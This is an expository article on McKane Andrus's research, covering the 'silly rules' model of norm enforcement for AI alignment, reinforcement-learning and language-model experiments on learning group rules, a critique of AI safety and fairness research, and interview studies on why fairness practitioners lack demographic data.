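# McKane Andrus on silly rules, AI alignment and demographic data for fairness

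## Who is McKane Andrus, and how does the work connect AI safety with fairness?

McKane Andrus is a researcher who has published on AI alignment and algorithmic fairness. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, and algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions serve some groups worse than others. Andrus wrote nearly all of this work with co-authors.

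Andrus took undergraduate degrees in computer science and interdisciplinary studies at the University of California, Berkeley, and then a master's in human-robot interaction. As a student, Andrus did some research at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose researchers try to make advanced AI systems reliably beneficial to people. Andrus worked from January 2020 to August 2022 at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with civil-society groups, according to The Org's career profile, *McKane Andrus*. The Partnership on AI's staff biography says Andrus worked on the legal and organisational obstacles to using demographic data, meaning data on group membership such as race, gender, age or disability. Andrus began doctoral research at the University of Washington in September 2022. In November 2025, a paper on activism and data that Andrus wrote with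 Sucheta Ghoshal and Sayamindu Dasgupta won an honourable mention at a computing conference, according to news from the university's Human Centered Design & Engineering department (University of Washington, 2025).

### Alignment and unwritten rules

Engineers usually steer an AI system by giving it an objective, often a score to maximise. The system is aligned if that objective matches the goals of the people it affects. Such an objective is hard to write down because people leave so much of what they expect from one another unsaid. One popular answer is to require AI systems to follow human laws and social norms. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019), Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield argue that nobody can simply write those rules into a system.

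Their first example is a numerical speed limit. Even with a rule this precise, deciding whether a driver broke it can depend on visibility and whether children were nearby. Many other rules exist only as shared expectations about what everyone else would disapprove of, and these differ between groups and change over time. Courts and regulators enforce some rules, at a cost and with mistakes, while ordinary people enforce others by criticising or shunning offenders, so the rules a group lives by can come to differ from the written ones. An AI system would have to learn many of these rules by watching people. Andrus and the co-authors use the word normativity for the human practice of classing some actions as punishable and punishing the people who do them. They want this practice to be legible to machines, so that a machine can tell which rules exist and how they work in practice.

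To help with that, they divide rules into two kinds. Following an important rule directly benefits someone else. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit lowers other people's risk of a crash. Following a silly rule gives nobody else a direct material benefit. If someone breaks a dress code by going out without a head covering, onlookers may take offence and may punish the offender, but they are materially no worse off.

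The paper's main illustration comes from an ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four hours or more a day making and mending arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm in smoke unless they are storing them. Over nine foraging trips in one season, the ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried and nine used, and the hunters shot most of their game with a shotgun. Smoking the wood may make the shaft harder and straighter, but smoking the feathers seems to do nothing for the arrow, and arrows work without being kept warm.

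A designer might ask an AI system to learn arrow-making by watching these men. A system that uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring people's goals from their behaviour, might work out which steps make an arrow fly and drop the others. It would then make good arrows but break the group's rules. The best evidence that these are rules, and not just habits, is how the others treat the one man who does things differently. His arrows are 2.3 metres long, while the usual length is 1.4 to 1.7 metres, and he decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he alone does not socialise with the rest of the village. Among the Awá, bright feathers belong to the world of spirits and ancestors, and women work them into the headbands and bracelets that men wear in religious rituals. "Silly" is therefore an outsider's description, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress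 that such rules can mean a great deal to those who keep them.

The authors offer this case of one village and one nonconformist as a thought experiment, and it fits their definition rather loosely. The definition depends on whether other people gain when someone complies, whereas the arrow example depends on whether the arrow works better. Both tests give the same result for smoked feathers, but they can differ in other cases. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets mainly protects the rider, so it is close to silly under the definition, though hardly anyone would call it pointless. The distinction between silly and important rules is still useful when the authors go on to use a simulated group to ask whether silly rules that take little effort to follow help members judge if their neighbours will enforce the important ones.

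### Group fairness and missing labels

A designer who wants a fair system faces a different gap in information. Group fairness means parity between groups, either in how often a system accepts people or in how often it makes mistakes about them. (Individual fairness, the main alternative, requires that similar people receive similar treatment.)

If an employer's screening software passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's selection rate is 60% of the men's. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule: a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence that the procedure works against the group with the lower rate. This hypothetical software fails the test because it would have had to pass at least 40 women. Failing triggers closer scrutiny but does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

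Now suppose the employer never recorded anyone's gender. It knows only that 80 of the 200 applicants passed, an overall rate of 40%. That total is consistent with the unequal outcome just described, but also with 40 men and 40 women passing, which would give a ratio of 1, meaning equal pass rates. The employer cannot compute the ratio without group labels.

Even with labels, somebody has to decide which kind of parity matters for the job. If exactly 50 of the men and 30 of the women were qualified, and the software passed exactly those people, it made no mistakes but still fails the four-fifths rule. Two of Andrus's later papers are about the earlier step of getting the labels. One is a 2021 interview study on why practitioners lack them, and the other is a 2022 paper on the harm that collecting them can do.

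### The critique of AI safety

Andrus combined technical AI research with social criticism before joining the Partnership on AI. Andrus's entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists two more papers from the 2019 conference where the silly-rules paper appeared. *On Serving Two Masters*, a two-page paper and the only one listed without a co-author, is subtitled "Directing Critical Technical Practice towards Human-Compatibility in AI". Critical technical practice is the computer scientist Philip Agre's name for engineering in which engineers keep questioning their own assumptions. *Towards a Just Theory of Measurement*, written with Thomas Krendl Gilbert, proposes a "social measurement assurance program" for machine learning. In metrology, a measurement assurance program is a laboratory's routine for checking that its measurements stay within known error.

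Andrus's fullest published account of AI safety came soon afterwards. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021), which they had presented at a symposium in 2020, compares three research communities by the danger each focuses on. The other authors are Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and Tom Zick. The names are in alphabetical order, so Andrus's being listed first does not indicate a leading role.

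AI safety researchers, as the authors describe them, worry that a highly capable system could escape its designers' control and cause human extinction. They respond by forecasting what AI will be able to do and by working on alignment. The authors take no position on how likely extinction is. Researchers in fair machine learning worry about inequity, and they respond with fairness criteria like those in the hiring example. The third community, which the authors call human-in-the-loop autonomy, works on robots, automated vehicles and systems such as power grids that include people. It worries about accidents, and its methods come largely from control theory. For example, an automated car changing lanes might plan around a prediction of what the other drivers will do, and fall back on a mathematically guaranteed safe manoeuvre if one of them does something outside the expected range.

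The criticism of all three is that researchers take the part of a social problem that their mathematics can handle and treat it as the whole problem, seldom asking where their idea of the danger came from. Robotics researchers can model a person as a disturbance, like a gust of wind. In fair machine learning, choosing a criterion means judging which biases matter, and some criteria cannot all be met at once.

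In AI safety, Andrus and co-authors single out cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known formalism that treats a person and a robot as players in a game where the robot has to learn what the person wants. They point out that researchers can read this game as an interface between one user and one machine, or as an exercise in mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules so that players with their own aims produce a desired result. A student should be able to notice when a project shifts between these readings. They also object that such work tends to start from objectives and perfectly rational agents, and so inherits old disputes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The objection is fair, since what humans want is much harder to define when they disagree.

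To make the criticism usable, Andrus and colleagues borrow five "abstraction traps" from a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and others. These are mistakes engineers make when they draw a boundary around the system they study and forget what they left outside. Andrus and colleagues recommend working through the traps in reverse order, starting with solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve a political problem. A team should first ask whether a technical solution is worth designing at all. Designers fall into the next, the ripple effect trap, when they overlook how a system changes the society around it. Researchers on automated vehicles, for example, have mostly added the effects on traffic and roads to their models as variables, without questioning whether such cars should dominate future transport.

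The formalism trap is using a mathematical definition in place of something it cannot capture, as when people judge a decision by the procedure behind it but the engineer measures only outcomes. The portability trap is using a tool in a setting it does not suit. Lending and pretrial detention both use risk scores, for example, but a bank and a criminal court are very different institutions. The last trap, framing, is drawing the model's boundary so that it leaves out people or institutions that shape the result. The authors credit all three communities with trying to escape this last trap, but they think that is not enough, because a researcher can widen the model and still put off asking whether the field chose the right danger to begin with.

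As a remedy, the authors propose changing graduate training. Graduate students teach undergraduates, do much of the new research and later run teams in industry, yet most ethics teaching in computer science reaches only undergraduates. The authors doubt that more coursework would be enough, and propose something like the clinics of medical and law schools. Students would work with real clients over a long period under a professor's supervision, and learn to explain to them what a technical model leaves out. The authors leave the details to future work and report no trial of the idea, so it is unclear whether clinic-trained researchers would build better systems.

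The wider critique rests on a historical reading of selected papers, not a systematic sample of the literature. Gilbert and Andrus did know the field well, since Gilbert was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Andrus had worked there. But Andrus and colleagues overstate the case when they write that extended social inquiry in AI safety stops at catastrophic risk. The silly-rules paper, which came out of the same centre, begins with an ethnography and is about rules on matters such as dress and feathers. It also partly supports their complaint, because its simulated people revise their beliefs by exact Bayesian arithmetic. A safety researcher could reasonably answer that nobody can prove anything about a system without simplifying it first. Andrus and colleagues accept that technical work will always need abstractions, but they ask that researchers be able to defend their choice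 of abstraction to the people who will live with the results.

Part of this description is now out of date. In 2020, Andrus and colleagues could describe AI safety as a young field concerned with the alignment of future systems, and they named the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency as the meeting place of the fairness community. That conference now includes safety research on deployed products. The papers that the University of Washington (2026) lists from the June 2026 conference include *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents the safety features of AI agents already in use.

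Andrus contributed to this more practical kind of work by co-writing *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* with 21 others, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was first author on the silly-rules paper. It appeared as a preprint in 2022 and a journal article in 2024. The paper is about software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees, which already raises the question of whose values a system should serve.

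The complaint about method has held up better than the description of the field. In October 2026 the same University of Washington department announced a preprint, *Unpacking AI Alignment*, in which Matthew Bilik, Emily Tseng and three co-authors argue that alignment research does not effectively specify how AI systems should behave.

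## How can pointless rules help a group, and why would an AI system need to recognise them?

People can rely on an important rule only if others will enforce it, and the direct way to find out is to be there when someone breaks it. This can be dangerous, since a driver may discover in a crash that nobody enforces the speed limit. Watching how people react to a breach of the dress code is safer, and it can be informative because bystanders who object to a bare head may also object to dangerous driving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this idea mathematically, adapting an earlier model by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, and ran simulations with it.

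### The model

Everyone in the simulated group knows its rules. Before each interaction, every member chooses whether to stay or leave. Those who leave score 0 from then on and have no reason to return, because they learn nothing more about the group from outside. The simulation uses chance to pair up those who stay, pick a rule for each pair, and decide which of the two is the victim and which is the bystander. An outsider, called the scofflaw, then obeys or breaks the rule.

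Members are either punishers, who always punish a violation when they are the bystander, or non-punishers, who never do. Punishers lose c by signalling their type in advance, so the scofflaw obeys if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains R if the scofflaw obeys and loses R if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gets nothing either way, but the two members still see each other's signals and each learns whether the other is a punisher.

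Members do not know how many punishers the group has. Leaving c aside, membership is worth having only if punishers make up more than half. Each member starts with an estimate and revises it by Bayes' rule, which here means adding each encounter to a count. A starting belief of 1.2:0.8 works as if the member had already met 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, which gives an estimate of 60%. If the next person is a non-punisher, the count becomes 1.2:1.8 and the estimate drops to 40%, which makes leaving look attractive. In a group where 60% really are punishers, four members in ten will meet a non-punisher first. Ten encounters that include six punishers would bring the count to 7.2:4.8, and the estimate would still be 60%. After ten encounters, only about 17% of members will have an estimate below half.

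Silly rules supply the extra encounters. Their density, d, is the share of interactions they govern. At d = 0.9, members can observe their neighbours in ten interactions, on average, for every important one that could hurt them.

Silly interactions come on top of the important ones and do not replace them. The authors imagine them packed into the same stretch of time. This needs a correction, because members value later rewards less, and extra interactions would otherwise push the important ones further into the future. The discount factor γ is the number that multiplies a reward for each interaction of delay. The authors replace it with

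γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ).

If the discount factor γ is 0.9 without silly rules, it becomes 0.99 when the density of silly rules, d, is 0.9. A delay of ten interactions at 0.99 reduces a reward's value about as much as a delay of one interaction at 0.9. The paper proves that, with this correction, the expected total from important interactions is the same at every density below 1.

They also prove that if signalling is free, more silly rules are better. They measure this by the value of perfect information, which is how much more a member could expect to gain by knowing the true share of punishers from the start. This value falls to zero as d approaches 1. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then makes a final decision about whether to stay. At d = 0.9999 that is 100 interactions, of which on average only 0.01 are important, so the member learns a great deal at very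 little risk. As d rises further, the member observes more interactions at even lower risk.

Signalling does cost something in the simulations, and silly rules multiply the bill. Take R = 1 and 60% punishers. A victim in an important interaction can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and a member is the victim half the time, so the expected gain is 0.1 per important interaction. At d = 0.9, a punisher who signals every time pays 10c over the same period. Above c = 0.01 the signalling costs more than the protection is worth, and a punisher who knew the true figures would leave. With no silly rules, the same c would use up only a tenth of the gain. (The paper's wording is unclear on whether punishers pay in every interaction or only as bystanders, and its printed payoff formulas have inconsistent signs. If punishers pay only as bystanders, the limit is 0.02.)

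### Three simulations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each combination of settings. Each member had one important interaction per timestep on average, and a group counted as alive while it had at least two members.

They began with a stable group in which 60% of members were punishers. Each member started with a belief of 30:20, as if they had already met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Meeting one more non-punisher would lower their estimate of the share of punishers only from 60% to about 59%. Members had so little left to learn that silly rules brought costs and no benefit. At c = 0.02, the groups with the highest density of silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the lowest kept their size throughout.

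Next they simulated a false alarm. The share of punishers was still 60%, but the starting belief was now 1.2:0.8, so members had lost confidence for no good reason. When signalling placed little burden on members, about 75% of the groups at d = 0.9 lasted 250 timesteps, with an average of 50 members, about half their starting size. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse, and those that survived lost most of their members before settling down. So silly rules limited the damage from the false alarm but did not prevent it.

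In the last simulation, members had the same uncertain beliefs, but only 40% were actually punishers, so members were better off leaving. Most groups with many silly rules collapsed within a few timesteps, while groups with fewer took much longer. The authors call this adaptability and count fast collapse as a success. That makes sense when people can leave for a payoff of 0, but less sense for a society whose members have nowhere else to go.

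### What an AI system could get wrong

The authors expect an AI system that ignores the difference between silly and important rules to make two mistakes. One is to mispredict which rules people follow in a new place. Important rules serve a purpose, so they should differ between places only for a reason, whereas silly rules can differ arbitrarily. Suppose a system learns in one town that people cover their heads and drive slowly near schools. If it expects both rules in the next town with equal confidence, it will be too sure of the head coverings and not sure enough of the speed limit.

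The other mistake is to give equal weight to every rule the system sees people enforce. This works as long as the system can follow them all. Once that becomes too hard, it will cut back on all of them equally, when it should keep following the important rules and cut back only on the silly ones.

Sorting rules like this is hard because a rule can change from silly to important. Hadfield gave the example of face masks in a September 2020 talk, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* A year earlier, wearing one in the street would have broken an unwritten rule about dress, but by the time of the talk, masks were "not silly at all". An AI system that still treated them as a matter of fashion would have missed their importance in the pandemic.

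Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open what happens when machines join a group but do not help enforce its silly rules. They ask whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignore such rules would affect human drivers in the same way as a lower density of silly rules, by giving them fewer chances to see how bystanders behave. In their model, the effect could be worse, because members assume that anyone who does not signal is not a punisher. If 25 machines that do not signal join a group of 100 people that includes 60 punishers, the apparent share of punishers drops from 60% to 48%. People might then leave even if the machines would have enforced every important rule.

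Machines that do enforce silly rules could cause a different problem. The authors wonder whether this would harden the rules and change what they mean to people. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a related worry that robots trained on old texts, such as children's stories from 20 years ago, could keep alive norms that people have dropped.

### Weak points in the argument

The argument depends on people who enforce silly rules also enforcing important ones. The model assumes this by giving each member a single type that covers both kinds of rule. Real people may be strict about dress but ignore fraud, or the reverse. If the two habits were unrelated, watching people enforce a dress code would reveal nothing about whether they would report fraud. This kind of simulation cannot show how closely the habits go together in real people.

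The assumption that types are fixed is also doubtful. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that rules about how to punish vary substantially between societies, which suggests that people learn them from those around them. If so, others might copy a single conspicuous case of enforcing a rule or failing to enforce it. The simulated members also treat the share of punishers as constant while people are leaving. But only punishers incur c for signalling, so they have the most reason to leave when it rises, and their departure makes the group worse for those who stay.

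More seriously, the model leaves out the burden of obeying. The only person in it who obeys or breaks rules is the scofflaw, who is not a member of the group, so the effort of keeping a silly rule is never counted against the group. A fair calculation would include the time Awá men spend smoking feathers and the isolation of the one man who breaks the rules. As it stands, the result applies to rules that are easy to follow as well as easy to enforce.

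The authors also claim that all human societies are likely to develop silly rules. Their simulations do not show this, because the authors set the density of silly rules in each group by hand. A benefit to the group does not explain how the rules started, and other explanations are possible. For example, silly rules may be an easy way to show membership, or people may have passed them down along with useful customs because nobody could tell which was which.

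The 2019 paper's model assumes that every member already knows the rules, which is awkward for AI alignment because the paper starts from the problem that machines do not. Simulated members use each other's signals only to learn who will enforce the rules, but a newcomer also has to learn what the rules are. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) covers this second kind of learning, treating approval and punishment as signals to bystanders of what counts as acceptable. The 2019 paper's advice to AI designers is a reasonable inference, but it was not tested on an AI system.

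### Agents that have to learn to punish

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield later worked with DeepMind researchers on an experiment whose agents start with no knowledge of rules or punishment. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, moved around a two-dimensional world eating 24 kinds of berry worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. By then it had eaten so many others that the poisonous kind was hard to identify.

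Agents could also zap each other with a beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. Some populations had no taboos. In others, eating the poisonous berry made an agent appear a different colour to the others, and anyone who zapped an agent marked this way made a net gain of 15 points. A third set of populations had this taboo and an identical one on a harmless berry.

Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. They learned to with the important taboo, and learned faster when the silly taboo was added. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the 2022 journal version by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, compares 15 populations that had only the important taboo with 15 that had both. Populations with both taboos earned significantly more reward in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten training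 periods, although the difference in the sixth was not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. These totals account for the reward lost through zapping. The advantage did not last to the end of training.

The researchers attribute the silly rule's benefit to practice. Agents had to become good at punishing before others had a reason to avoid taboo berries, and a second taboo gave them more offenders to practise on. Later in training, agents with two taboo berries ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one. The researchers also put trained agents alone in an empty room with a single object. Agents from the silly-rule populations were quicker to zap a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry, so the difference lay in what each agent had learned, not just in how the agents around it behaved.

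This is good evidence that a pointless rule can help a group of learners, but it supports a different mechanism from the one in the 2019 paper. The berry agents cannot leave their group, so they do not have to judge whether it is worth staying in. The link between enforcing silly and important rules is again built in, since a marked agent looks the same and is worth the same whichever taboo it broke. The researchers also did not test a second useful taboo in place of the silly one, which might have given just as much practice and also prevented some harm.

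The size of the benefit also depended on the set-up. In the 2020 paper, Köster and colleagues varied the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison worked. The silly rule tended to help more in larger groups and on harder problems, but not consistently. It helped most with eight players, the number in the main experiment, among the group sizes they tried. They acknowledge that they supplied both the taboos and the reward for enforcing them, so the experiment does not show how either would arise.

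### Language models as newcomers

In the 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argued that AI systems should align with the changing norms of human groups rather than have a fixed set of values built in. For this to work, a system has to be able to join an unfamiliar group and work out its rules. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-authored, tested whether language models can do this. A small model, Gemma-3 4B, discussed difficult exam questions with two established models, which shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden rule and otherwise replied "No response."

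The researchers used 48 silly rules, such as including a star emoji or writing "drendal" instead of "and". Across 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watched at first and then took part more and more. When it had only a memory of its last ten discussions, it largely failed to follow the rules, and using a Claude Sonnet model did not solve the problem.

Results improved when the researchers added a "normative module", in which a language model edits the newcomer's message to fit the group's rule. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, messages followed the rules about 69% of the time on average, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. The easiest rules, which required adding a symbol or a fixed phrase, were followed 61% of the time, compared with 17% for rules that set an exact count.

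The researchers then gave individual established models a habit that nobody enforced, such as using a particular word. Newcomers copied these habits along with the rule, and those that followed the rule better also copied the habits more. In one case the module correctly identified a lightning-bolt symbol as the group's requirement, but it also listed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

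It is sensible for a newcomer to copy harmless habits when it cannot tell what will get it excluded, so the researchers made copying a disadvantage. They limited replies to 200 words and gave the established models long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Wynn and colleagues cite earlier research that found children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside, but the language models kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

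The copying is good evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the models imitate behaviour without working out which parts of it the group enforces. The word-limit result is harder to interpret, because the models were already bad at rules that require tracking a whole reply, and some of the drop may reflect poor control of length. Most of the models were also small, and the large gap between Gemma 4 31B and the other two editors suggests that stronger models could do better.

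The experiment is about telling a rule from a habit. A system has to do this before it can tell an important rule from a silly one, which is the step Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had in mind. Since every rule was silly, the results cannot show whether a model would expect one town's dress code to apply in the next town, or which rules it would follow when it could not follow them all. The researchers also did not measure whether having silly rules benefited the established models.

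## Why do fairness practitioners often lack demographic data?

The employer in the hiring example could not compare pass rates because it had never recorded anyone's gender. Companies that want to test their systems for bias often have the same problem. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. They interviewed fairness practitioners, people whose job includes finding or reducing bias in an organisation's algorithms, and others who knew the relevant rules. They presented the study at a conference in March 2021, so it describes practice at about that time.

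### The interviews

The researchers interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations. 80% worked in the US, and 34 people worked at for-profit technology companies. They included engineers, managers, researchers, outside consultants and four legal or policy specialists. In video calls of 60 to 75 minutes, they described successful and failed attempts to use demographic data to look for bias. The researchers first labelled passages in a quarter of the transcripts by topic, without a fixed list of topics. They grouped the labels into themes, turned the themes into a list of codes, and applied that list to all the interviews, extending it as they went.

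Almost every interviewee described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Virtually every company that collected its own data had gender and age, and often used them to test for bias. Few interviewees could see data on race unless they worked in hiring, healthcare or parts of finance, so most did not try to test for racial bias. Consultants, and companies that sell software to other companies, generally had very little sensitive data of any kind.

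Interviews like these can show what kinds of obstacle exist and how one leads to another, but not how common each one is. The researchers found people through their own professional networks, referrals, mailing lists, LinkedIn searches and published articles about fairness work, which probably favoured companies that already took some interest in fairness. The main finding does fit earlier evidence that Andrus and colleagues cite. In a 2019 study by Kenneth Holstein and others, most of the practitioners surveyed said they would find it very useful to have tools that test fairness without individuals' demographic data.

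### Lawyers, targets and publicity

Many of the obstacles came from outside the practitioners' own teams. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) influenced decisions even though most interviewees worked in the US. It gives stricter protection to special category data, which includes race, health and sexual orientation but not gender or age. Companies likewise tended to have data on gender and age rather than on the special categories. Few interviewees thought the GDPR completely ruled out collecting data on race, but their companies usually preferred to avoid the risk.

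Companies also tried to collect only the data they needed, and several interviewees had seen requests for demographic data rejected for this reason. A team may be unable to show that it needs data on race until it has found a racial disparity, but it cannot look for one without the data. Companies could guess people's race instead, but privacy laws let people ask what data a company holds about them, and it was unclear whether this covered guesses. A company might therefore have to tell customers that it had guessed their race.

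Discrimination law often discouraged companies from collecting demographic data. A company that measures a disparity creates a record of it. That record could help someone sue if the company then does nothing, either because the remedy conflicts with other priorities or because nobody knows what the remedy is. One product manager described lawyers weighing the benefits of testing against the risk that the results would leak or come out in litigation. With few court decisions to go on, a cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude that not collecting the data was safest.

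Clearer rules made it easier to get and use demographic data. US hiring companies often had race and gender data in the categories of a standard federal form, and used it to check their models against the four-fifths rule. Healthcare organisations often needed demographic data for treatment anyway.

Practitioners also had to justify their work by its effect on business targets. Suppose a voice assistant fails 10% of the time for most users but 30% of the time for a group that makes up 2% of them. Removing this disparity would lower the overall failure rate only from 10.4% to 10%, so a manager judged on that rate has little reason to pay for it. Some interviewees argued instead that the change would serve the group better and so benefit the company, but if this qualitative argument failed, the company might drop the work.

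Another worry was bad publicity, since users who already didn't trust a company with their data might be suspicious if it began asking about their race. But some companies started collecting limited demographic data after the public criticized their services as biased.

### Guessing race from a surname and address

The finance interviewees said that US lenders must collect demographic data for mortgages but are "nearly barred" from collecting it for other kinds of credit. The second claim is too strong. Another participant in the same study said federal law allowed optional surveys, though very few customers answered them. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) also found that lenders may ask borrowers their race but generally don't. This may be partly because the law requires lenders that collect such data to test for discrimination.

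Lenders usually estimate race instead, with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Researchers first developed it to study racial disparities in healthcare, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, also used it, and in 2014 published an assessment of the method, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025). Lenders followed the regulator's example. The method combines two sources of information by Bayes' rule:

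P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to a given race. The second is the share of people of that race who live in the area. Both come from census figures. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results for all races to add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. An applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's white people and 3 in 100,000 of its Black people. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black. Adding the area to the surname therefore raises the estimated chance that the applicant is Black from 40% to 67%.

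This calculation assumes that among people of the same race, surname and area are unrelated. The assumption fails if, for example, people of Vietnamese and Indian descent, both counted as Asian, have different surnames and live in different places. The census also often undercounts minority groups, and its surname files leave out many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). *STRATA* (2025), a paper on an alternative method, reports that BISG gets the race of 15.1% of Florida voters wrong. It also cites research on small-business lending in which errors of this kind distorted measured gaps in approval rates by up to 43%.

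Even random errors can hide discrimination. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. If one in five people labelled Black is actually white, and one in 20 people labelled white is actually Black, the measured rates will be 79% and 64%. The gap will look like 15 points when it is really 20. (This assumes that the mislabelled applicants are typical of their own groups. If they aren't, the error could go in either direction.)

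The people who build a lender's models often cannot see even these estimates. Interviewees in the 2021 study said a compliance team tested each finished model and sent it back if it appeared discriminatory. Black and colleagues, who interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, found that this separation between developers and compliance teams was still common. Lenders feared that using race to build a model, even to make it fairer, could count as illegal discrimination. One engineer said developers were told to change a model but could not see the analysis of what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its developers an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could run it, in case someone used repeated runs to work out the underlying demographic data.

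Black and colleagues also conclude that regulators' acceptance of BISG gave lenders a "perverse incentive" not to ask borrowers their race. Although the industry has decades of experience in testing for discrimination, lenders still have no established method for most other characteristics, such as disability.

### The practitioners' own doubts

Many interviewees in the 2021 study had doubts about collecting demographic data that permission would not have resolved. One was whether people would share it. When a social media company asked users if they would share more demographic information to make its search results more diverse, the consensus was no. Users wondered what the company would then stop showing them. A few practitioners were not confident that their employers would prevent other uses of the data. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026),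 which surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe, treats measuring fairness as ultimately dependent on people's willingness to share their data.

The answers people do give can be hard to interpret. One platform let users enter a "custom" gender, but users who chose it were not necessarily non-binary. "Unknown" could mean that a user had refused to answer or had never filled in the field. In US hiring, a product manager complained that the official categories dated from the 1960s and offered six boxes for race and two for gender. More detailed categories would describe people better but put fewer people in each group. A healthcare leader worried that a patient with a rare answer could end up in a group of one, leaving staff with no comparable patients to learn from.

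Combining attributes makes this much worse. Five attributes with four options each produce 4⁵ = 1,024 groups, so even 10,000 users would average fewer than ten per group. Some practitioners used written feedback from users and clients to find the groups a system was failing. But few felt they had the authority to decide which groups mattered, and some had to shelve tests that company policy did not call for.

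Others tested for whichever demographic attributes they had data on. One manager said their team prioritised gender because it could not collect other demographic data. Academic researchers do something similar. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 36 datasets used in fairness research and found that none recorded religion and only three recorded disability or health conditions. Privacy law cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers also tended to ignore data on wealth and social class when they had it.

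Opinions on inferred data varied by industry. Finance companies used it routinely, while a manager at a hiring company was "deeply opposed" to it. A practitioner at a social media company would not infer race or sexual orientation without people's fully informed consent. However, inferred race may sometimes be more useful than actual race. If users of a platform treat each other differently according to the race they perceive, a researcher studying that behaviour needs data on those perceptions. Collecting it would mean having people or software guess users' race, which could cause a backlash.

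Finally, practitioners often did not know what to do about bias once they had found it. The research literature offers many technical fixes but few examples of them working in real products. Healthcare practitioners were more confident because they could also change things outside the algorithm. In one case, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. The team looked into the cause instead of adjusting the model's predictions, and found that part of the problem was a lack of Spanish-language materials about the infection.

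If the team had deleted the language data to avoid discrimination, it would have lost the clue. Adjusting the predictions might have made the model's scores look fairer without helping any patients. The case comes from one participant's account, and Andrus and colleagues do not report whether patients did better afterwards. It still illustrates a use for demographic data other than correcting an algorithm.

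Andrus and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that demographic data should therefore be made easier to collect. They think many of the practitioners' doubts are about whether companies should have the data at all. They recommend that an organisation first decide what its fairness work is for and give the relevant teams the power to act on what they find. This is sensible advice, but it could also give a reluctant company another reason to wait, and it is hard to plan a remedy for a disparity that nobody has measured.

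### What has changed since 2021

Fairness testing has become more routine, but restrictions on demographic data still hinder it. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, published up to August 2025, in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. Many participants in the early studies had never tested a system for fairness, while those in studies published since 2023 more often described established procedures. Companies ran into data restrictions when, for example, they tried to recruit users from marginalised groups to test their products. The trend towards routine testing may not hold everywhere, because most of the studies relied on interviews and only nine included participants from Asia.

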